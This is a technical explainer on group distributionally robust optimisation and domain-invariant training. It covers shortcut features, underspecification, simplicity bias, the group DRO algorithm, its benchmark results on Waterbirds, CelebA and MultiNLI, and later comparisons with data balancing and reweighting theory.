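# Group distributionally robust optimisation and domain-invariant training: where they help, and where they fail when the data fit several explanations

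## What it means for data to fit several explanations

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and domain-invariant training are two families of machine-learning methods that aim to keep a model accurate when it is used on data that differ from its training data. Group DRO minimises the model's error on the group of training examples where that error is highest. Domain-invariant training seeks an internal representation of the inputs that behaves the same way in every setting the data come from. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) argued that the two families share a weakness because each produces only one model, although several quite different models may fit the training data equally well.

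### Training, shortcuts and groups

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each made up of an input x and a label y, and searches for a function f that maps inputs to labels. This function is the predictor, or model. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a prediction is. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

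(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers then check the model on held-out data, which come from the same distribution but were not used in training. A good score means the model has done more than memorise its examples, but it supports no conclusion about data from any other distribution. The distribution that supplies the labelled training data is called the source, and the one on which the model has to work is called the target.

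*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them reduces its error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on a cow on a sandy beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows on a beach. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports measurements from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations got 19.06% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from nine other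 locations in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

The terms "intended feature" and "shortcut feature" come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The intended feature is the property that the label is meant to track, here the shape of the animal. A shortcut feature, here the background, is associated with the label in training but need not be elsewhere. Which feature is intended depends on what people want. A model that labels pictures of birds should use the animal's shape and ignore the background's texture, whereas a model that labels traffic signs can reasonably put colour or texture ahead of shape. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers often call a correlation spurious when the features a model uses differ from those its developers had in mind.

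Each combination of label and shortcut feature defines a group of pictures: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Suppose 1,000 pictures include 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, and 25 pictures in each of the other groups. Those 50 pictures are counterexamples, since the background points to the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0% because it mislabels every cow on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal 90% of the time on any background scores 90% on both measures, so choosing by average accuracy would wrongly select the background classifier.

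### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. This is a problem if those predictors behave differently on other distributions, because arbitrary details of training then determine which one the developers get.

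The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a transmission rate of 0.5 a day with an infectious period of 5 days fits them as well as 0.4 with 10 days, since both give 0.3. They fitted two such parameter pairs to the same early counts and got forecasts of peak infections that differed by orders of magnitude.

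Underspecification differs from what is called structural failure, in which the shortcut improves prediction on the source data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Their suspicion may rest on facts that the picture does not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on the source data has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, some predictor that uses the intended feature does as well on the source data as any other, but training may still return a different one.

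To find out whether working systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In one test they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary validation pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They were then given a stress test, which probes behaviour that held-out accuracy does not determine. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. The wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, since the fall in the mean shows only that pixelation is hard. The copies differed only in their seed, and their validation scores gave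 no reliable hint of which would cope best.

D'Amour and colleagues used the same protocol to find shortcut features, which pixelation is not. They fine-tuned a hundred versions of the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. High accuracy on the task evidently did not require the stronger stereotype. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, describes such cases as ones in which the data fail to refute many qualitatively different explanations. An explanation here is a rule that would account for the labels.

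### The near-optimal set

Lee and colleagues gather the competing explanations into a set. Let F be all the predictors that a given kind of model can express, and let R(f) be the expected loss of f on the source. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

F_ε = { f in F : R(f) ≤ ε }

It contains every predictor that does well on the source, whatever feature it uses.

Held-out source data cannot show which members of this set will do better on the target. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers. Each member is wrong on at most a share ε of source pictures, and wherever two members disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two members can therefore disagree on at most 2ε of source pictures. If ε is 1%, that is two pictures in a hundred. If ε is zero, they agree on essentially everything the source can produce, but may still disagree about every cow on sand. A bigger held-out set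 only gives a more precise estimate of each member's source error, and those errors differ by at most ε.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that source accuracy cannot be used to choose a model for the target without additional assumptions. D'Amour and colleagues do note that larger image models with more training data have tended to improve on both ordinary tests and robustness tests. But those comparisons are between models that clearly differ in accuracy, and the problem here is choosing between models that are equally accurate on the source data.

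### A few counterexamples, or none

The background classifier gets only the 50 counterexamples wrong out of 1,000 pictures, an error of 5%. A perfect animal classifier has an error of zero, so the background classifier is outside the near-optimal set for any tolerance below 5%. The data therefore contain evidence against the shortcut, but a training procedure may not make good use of it.

If we remove the 50 counterexamples, every remaining cow stands on grass and every remaining camel on sand. Both classifiers are then perfect on the source, so both belong to the near-optimal set even when ε is zero. Lee and colleagues call this a complete correlation. Another million pictures from the same source would not help, because it never produces a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Those two of the four groups are empty, so a method that gives extra weight to neglected groups has no examples there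 to weight.

The conditions can be hard to tell apart in practice, since one or two counterexamples among thousands look much like labelling mistakes. The distinction still matters for interpreting the experiments, because the standard benchmarks for group DRO contain a few counterexamples, and Lee and colleagues made their hardest tests by removing them.

### Simplicity bias

When several predictors fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn one that relies on the feature that is easier to learn, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each image by joining a small picture of a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the label. Networks of four standard designs reached 100% accuracy. Randomly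 replacing the vehicle half hardly changed their outputs, but randomly replacing the digit half left the outputs unrelated to the label. The networks relied almost entirely on the digits, although a network trained on the vehicle half alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

The correlation in that experiment was complete, but another of their experiments included counterexamples. It used synthetic data in which a simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time and many complex features could always predict it. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the simple feature was present, the networks used only that feature, and test accuracy settled at about 95% even after a wide search over training settings. Training accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, which suggests that the networks had memorised many of the exceptions without learning the rule that explained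 them.

Shah and colleagues designed these data to expose the bias, and they conjecture that it extends to ordinary data. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a milder pattern, in which complex features keep some of their influence when the simple feature is predictive only for certain subgroups. Under the extreme bias that Shah and colleagues found, every member of an ensemble (a set of independently trained networks) relied on the same simple feature. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore agree on a stress test because they share a shortcut, so their agreement is poor evidence that the data fit only one explanation.

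Whether more data would cure the bias depends on the counterexamples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it chose the predictor with the lowest total cost C + N·D. Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex intended feature displaces a simple shortcut once

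N > (C_intended − C_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

provided that the intended feature predicts the labels better. In experiments on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, the switching points they calculated correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks. Under a complete correlation the two features predict equally well. The denominator is then zero, and no quantity of data brings about the switch. Marty and colleagues do not discuss that case, but it follows from their formula.

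The simpler predictor is not a reliable choice in general either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that nobody has yet proved that preferring simpler individual models leads to good generalisation, even on data from the same distribution as the training data.

### What else a learner may have to go on

If the labelled source pictures fit several explanations equally well, choosing between them requires further information, and methods differ in what they need. Group DRO uses group labels, which record each picture's background as well as its animal, to find where a model makes errors. This helps when the data include counterexamples, such as cows off grass, but when every cow stands on grass, the background label only repeats the animal label.

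Data from several labelled domains can also help distinguish between explanations. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation, a form of domain-invariant training, is designed to find the stable link. Pooling the two collections would hide the difference. If every cow in both countries had stood in green pasture and every camel on sand, grass would have seemed as reliable as shape.

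A learner may also have unlabelled target data, which are pictures from the place where the model must work. Domain-adversarial training, another domain-invariant method, uses them to make the model's internal representations of source and target pictures hard to tell apart. Lee and colleagues use them to compare candidate predictors. They count two predictors as one if both give the same answers on every target picture, which reduces an enormous space of functions to a finite list of answer patterns. On unlabelled pictures of cows on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier disagree, but the learner cannot tell from these pictures which is right.

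A few target labels can rule out some of the explanations that fit the training data. For example, a single correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand rules out the classifier that relies on the background. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that can decide between two candidates in this way. Such a test requires someone to collect and label pictures from the target.

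Lee and colleagues contend that earlier robust methods, including group DRO and domain-adversarial training, "only consider a single solution even in situations where multiple explanations exist", and so cannot resolve a real ambiguity. Their own method trains several predictors that fit the source and disagree on the target, then picks one using a few target labels. They predict that the robust methods fail under a complete correlation, and they attribute this failure to learning only one function. The prediction could be right even if this is not the cause. Group DRO in its usual form trains on neither target pictures nor target labels, so it may do worse than a method that uses both mainly because it lacks that information. Domain-adversarial training is a fairer test of the proposed cause, because it does train on the unlabelled target pictures.

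## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs

Group DRO can greatly improve accuracy on the worst group when the training data contain counterexamples to a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three tasks where they knew the shortcut in advance: telling waterbirds from landbirds, telling blond hair from dark hair, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Accuracy on the worst group was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Unlike the models in most earlier work on robust optimisation, these networks could fit their training data perfectly, and group DRO gained little on two of the three tasks until the researchers prevented them from fitting the data that closely.

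### Three tasks with a known shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which marks each bird's pixels, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

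The bird training set has 4,795 pictures, and its smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list the other groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water. The counterexamples are the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water, which together make up 5% of the training set.

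Unlike the training set, the test set has half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, which gives 642 pictures of waterbirds on land according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so the average describes accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour (blond or dark), with gender as the shortcut feature. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 1,387 show blond men. The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so predicting "not blond" for every man is right 98% of the time, while gender is a less reliable guide to a woman's hair colour.

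MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the pairs, and they often used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. A classifier that relies on those words will misclassify a pair such as "The office was empty" and "There was nobody in the office", where the second sentence follows from the first. Three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. The labels needed to compute accuracy by group on the official test set are not public, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public examples and split them into new training, validation and test sets.

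The two image tasks used a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on other photographs and then fine-tuned. The sentence-pair task used a pretrained BERT, which was also fine-tuned.

### From a set of mixtures to a single group

Distributionally robust optimisation in general begins with a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet. It then looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set:

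min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

Everything depends on the choice of 𝒬. One option is to include every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. If the distance is large, the set takes in implausible distributions, and a model trained against those can be needlessly pessimistic. Group DRO uses a narrower set. Let P₁ to P_m be the distributions of the m groups. The set contains their mixtures, meaning every distribution of the form

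Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. On Waterbirds, this means that the target may contain any proportion of waterbirds on land, but those birds must come from the same distribution as the waterbirds on land in training.

Write R_g(θ) for the expected loss in group g. The expected loss under a mixture is then the weighted average q₁R₁(θ) + … + q_mR_m(θ). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. Suppose the four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. Every mixture has a loss between 0.1 and 2.0, and only the mixture made up entirely of the last group reaches 2.0. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a maximum over m groups, and the objective becomes

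min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

In practice, the developers replace R_g with the average loss over the training examples in group g. They have to know the group for each training example, but not for new examples, because the network receives only the picture or the sentences.

### The training algorithm

Computing every group's loss over the whole training set before each small change to the network would be far too slow. Sagawa and colleagues therefore went back to the weighted form of the objective and adjusted the weights during training. The network's parameters move so as to lower the weighted loss, while the weights q move so as to raise it. If L_g is the current loss of group g and η is a step size, the new weight is

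q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(ηL_h)

The exponential gives groups with larger losses larger multipliers, and the division makes the weights add up to one again. The table shows one update for the four losses above, with equal starting weights and η = 0.5.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.18 |
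| Landbirds on water | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.45 |

The weighted loss rises from 0.68 to 1.03, and the next change to the network is mostly aimed at reducing the loss on waterbirds on land. If the losses stayed the same, a second weight update would raise that group's weight from 0.45 to 0.66. If further training made all four losses equal, the multipliers would also be equal and the weights would stop changing.

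This example uses the losses of all four groups at once. Sagawa and colleagues analysed an algorithm that instead picks one group at random, with equal probability, and draws one example from it. The algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example, and rescales all the weights. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight. Starting from equal weights, a draw from the waterbirds on land with a loss of 2.0 would raise that group's weight to 0.48 and lower each of the others to 0.17. A draw from the landbirds on land with a loss of 0.1 would raise that group's weight only to 0.26. Over many draws, the group with the highest loss gains the most weight.

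Practical versions process a small batch of examples at each step. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes a version that averages each group's losses within the batch, updates the group weights from those averages and then takes one gradient step on the weighted sum. Sagawa and colleagues found that training with group DRO took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They also found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, became unstable in some settings. Updating the weights gradually avoids these jumps between groups.

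They also proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). After T steps with m groups, the expected error is at most proportional to m√(log m)/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m²(log m)/ε² examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduced this to about m(log m)/ε², close to the minimum for any algorithm, by drawing one example from every group at each step or by choosing the group with a multi-armed bandit algorithm. With four or six groups the reduction is modest. Neither guarantee extends to deep networks, whose losses are not convex, so the case for using the algorithm on them rests on experiments.

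### Why perfect training accuracy defeats the objective

A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, which also brings the average loss and the worst-group loss close to zero. Such a network is nearly optimal under both ERM and group DRO, so the group DRO objective does not favour a network that recognises birds over one that recognises backgrounds and has memorised the exceptions. The group weights also effectively stop changing, because each update multiplies them by roughly exp(0) = 1.

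Sagawa and colleagues first trained with standard settings until the networks fitted the data, using 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA. Training accuracy was at least 99% in every group. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO reached average test accuracies of 94.8% and 94.7%, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. They describe the two methods as performing similarly, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 76.9% and ERM's was 60.0%. The argument about zero loss concerns where training ends, so the group weights may still have affected which of the many perfect fits the network reached, and on Waterbirds they perhaps did.

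The networks generalised poorly to waterbirds on land. They classified the 56 training pictures correctly but did much worse on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined why, using a simpler method that gives more weight to examples from small groups. They explain the failure by how much a network has to memorise. A network that classifies by background must memorise the few pictures where the background is misleading, while one that classifies by the bird must memorise all the pictures where the bird is hard to recognise. When the background is the cleaner signal and few pictures contradict it, using the background requires less memorisation, and they argue that training favours the solution that requires less.

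They tested this on 3,000 simulated examples. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of them, and the intended feature was much noisier than the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut feature with noise, or kept it but made counterexamples as common as ordinary examples. On real photographs, larger models again had higher worst-group test error. On CelebA, the narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst training group wrong and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wide networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of their worst test group wrong.

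For linear classifiers, such a preference can come from the mathematics of training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the usual training methods find, among all classifiers that separate the examples by a fixed margin, the one with the smallest coefficients. A feature that varies over a wide range needs only a small coefficient, so these methods favour it. The researchers simulated data in which the shortcut varied over a wider range than the intended feature and disagreed with the label in about 10% of examples. The fitted classifier relied on the shortcut for most examples and fitted the rest with coordinates of pure random noise. Those coordinates do not help with new examples, so the classifier fails on new counterexamples although it classifies the training ones perfectly.

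### A strong penalty or an early stop

The remedy is regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first adds a penalty λ‖θ‖², which grows with the size of the network's parameters. They raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The second is early stopping. They stopped after one pass through the pictures, and after three passes through the sentence pairs instead of 20. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

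| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under a strong penalty the network can no longer memorise every exception, so some training examples must keep a substantial loss, and the objective determines which. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so a network can misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy. With ERM, training accuracy on this group was only 40.4%. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, however small that group is. It raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4% in training and 86.7% on the test set.

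Regularisation did not help ERM, and on both picture tasks it made performance on the worst group worse, as the table shows. The gain over standard training therefore came from combining regularisation with group DRO. The penalty or early stopping keeps the training loss high on any group the network has not really learned, and group DRO then focuses training on that group.

With the strong penalty, group DRO lost little or no average accuracy compared with ERM. It scored 93.5% against 95.8% on CelebA, and 96.6% against 95.7% on Waterbirds. The penalty did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell. Early stopping did help BERT, so it seems important to avoid a perfect fit, using whichever method suits the network.

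### An allowance for small groups

Even under the strong penalty, some groups generalised less well than others. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. The group with the worst training loss may not have the worst test loss, which is the loss that matters.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's loss that depends on the group's size n_g:

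min over θ of max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

The constant C sets the size of the allowance and was chosen by trying whole numbers from 0 to 5. The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on the gap between training and test loss often shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. With C = 2, which gave the best worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set, the allowance is 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 ≈ 0.03 for landbirds on land. The two groups then count as equally bad when the training loss is about 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

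Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, which removed more than a third of the worst group's errors, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalised, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. A larger allowance is not always better, since at C = 4 on Waterbirds the small groups improved while the large ones got worse. The same allowance would have no effect on ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change which network minimises it.

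### Comparison with upweighting

A simpler way to help small groups is to upweight them by sampling every group equally often. This uses the same group labels as group DRO but fixes the weights before training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty strength and stopping time for each method, and the size allowance for group DRO, before comparing them. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The standard errors in brackets reflect the limited number of test examples.

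| | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Upweighting alone accounts for most of the improvement over ERM on the two image tasks. Group DRO adds a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so 5.6 points is ten photographs, and the difference is about one and a half times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. Training with a different seed could also shift the scores, and the standard errors do not include that variation. The image results therefore favour group DRO only moderately.

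MultiNLI gives much stronger evidence. Group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points there, and upweighting did worse than ERM. Some groups are easier to fit than others, and equal weights don't adjust for that. Sagawa and colleagues think upweighting overemphasised the rare group and so worsened performance on the others. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, so a group the network has learned stops gaining weight relative to the rest.

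Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings and stopping time for all three methods by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels there too. The Waterbirds validation set also has the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. *Mind the GAP* reports 599 counterexamples in it, against 240 in the training set. Developers may lack such a validation set in practice, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with one as skewed as the training data.

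### A solution that no weighting can reach

For convex losses, upweighting with the right weights can in principle match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution then also minimises the average loss under some fixed set of weights. But finding those weights amounts to solving the group DRO problem, so the result doesn't save any work.

This equivalence fails without convexity. The paper's counterexample has two training examples and a single parameter. The larger of the two examples' losses is 0.6 at the group DRO solution. Every choice of weights leads to one of two other parameter values, where one of the examples has a loss of 1.0.

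Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give a version with explicit formulas, which makes the reason easier to see. Two groups have the losses

L₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) and L₂(w) = tanh(1 − w)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1. They add a tiny multiple of w² to each loss so that it has a lowest point. The negative values are harmless, since adding 1 to both losses would change nothing in the argument. At w = 0 both losses are 0.76. A move in either direction raises one of them, so w = 0 minimises the larger loss and is the group DRO solution.

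If the first loss has weight a and the second has weight 1 − a, the weighted loss at w = 0 is 0.76 for every a. At w = 3 the two losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, so the weighted loss is 0.02 with equal weights and lower if a is below one half. By symmetry, w = −3 does equally well if a is above one half. So no choice of a makes w = 0 the best point, and whichever point is best leaves one group with a loss close to 1. Both curves bend downwards at w = 0, so their equal-weight average has a local maximum there.

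The two objectives differ in this example, but the training algorithms may not differ in the same way. Słowik and Bottou argue that an algorithm that minimises a weighted loss while adjusting the weights would not settle on such a peak either. They conclude that running one of these algorithms is, in practice, much the same as minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. They also expect such peaks to be uncommon in very large networks. On that view, the 12.9 points on MultiNLI probably come from better weights found during training, not from a solution that weighting could never reach.

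### What the success required

Group DRO needs group labels, but they can be imperfect. In a further test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four attributes that have little to do with the shortcut: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true groups and 37.8% for ERM.

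In the experiments of *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO did worse than ERM when some group labels were missing. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 83% with complete labels to 44% with partial labels on Waterbirds, and from 80% to 40% on CelebA. ERM, which uses no group labels, reached 60% and 45%.

Group DRO also requires groups that the model can learn. Słowik and Bottou note that it cannot do better on a group than the same kind of model trained for that group alone. If one group consists of pictures from a bad camera, its loss may remain the highest whatever the network does. Training then concentrates on small gains there and can make performance on every other group much worse. They suggest subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss the model can achieve when trained on that group alone, so that training targets avoidable errors.

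The few counterexamples have to be correctly labelled and typical of those the model will be used on. Waterbirds mislabels three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. They also changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. The second figure comes from few photographs, because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, but a fall of almost 30 points is hard to attribute to chance. The group DRO objective considers mixtures of the groups in different proportions, but it assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, and the altered data break that assumption.

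Above all, group DRO needs counterexamples in the training data, such as the 240 pictures in Waterbirds that contradict a rule based only on the background. If a network memorises these pictures, its training loss on them is low even if it otherwise relies on the background. Regularisation limits memorisation, so that reliance raises the loss again. The success of group DRO on these benchmarks is therefore compatible with the argument of Lee, Yao and Finn, which concerns data without counterexamples. Without those 240 pictures, group DRO would take the maximum loss over only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and no penalty, early stopping or reweighting could reveal that a classifier used only the background.

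## Later rivals and uses of group DRO

Later researchers found simpler ways to get most of the gain that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO. Balancing the groups before training, or retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network, works about as well on images of birds and faces. Group DRO still does clearly better on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Nearly all of these comparisons use training data with a few counterexamples, so they measure how well each method uses those counterexamples but don't test how it performs without any.

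### Balancing the groups before training

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two ways of giving every group equal weight, upweighting and subsampling. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures.

They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They also added a fourth task, CivilComments, in which the model must tell toxic online comments from harmless ones. The shortcut is the mention of a group of people, such as Muslims or women. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

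| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Upweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of its MultiNLI score. On the other three tasks it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods that use group labels.

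Idrissi and colleagues' ERM scores are also higher than those of Sagawa and colleagues, by about 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. A wider search over settings, including the learning rate and batch size, evidently recovers much of what group DRO had seemed to add. But that search relied on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 points for group DRO, averaged over the four tasks. Using group labels in training, as group DRO does, added only 7.0 points over ERM, so the labels helped about twice as much in choosing a model as in training one.

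Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is an exception because its shortcut is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, which is a lot of data to discard to remove a weak correlation. Group DRO can make a smaller change to the group weights and still learn from all the pairs.

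Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through its training data, while group DRO took 39. Subsampling also hardly needs regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on the parameters, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12.0 for upweighting and 10.3 for group DRO.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation for this dependence on regularisation. It covers every method that repeatedly takes a step to reduce a weighted average of the training losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change during training. These methods include ERM, upweighting and group DRO.

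The argument is simplest for a linear model, which predicts θ·x, trained with the squared loss. If qᵢ is the current weight of example i and η is the step size, each step changes the parameters to

θ − η Σ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Whatever the weights, the parameters change by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the model has more parameters than there are examples, and no input is a linear combination of the others, such changes can reach only one parameter vector that fits all the labels.

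Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and −1, and training starts from θ = (0, 0, 0). Adding multiples a and b of the two inputs always gives (a, b, a + b). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1, b = −1 and θ = (1, −1, 0). Other vectors, such as (0, −2, 1), also fit both labels, but no choice of example weights leads to them. A larger weight on the second example only makes the model fit that example sooner.

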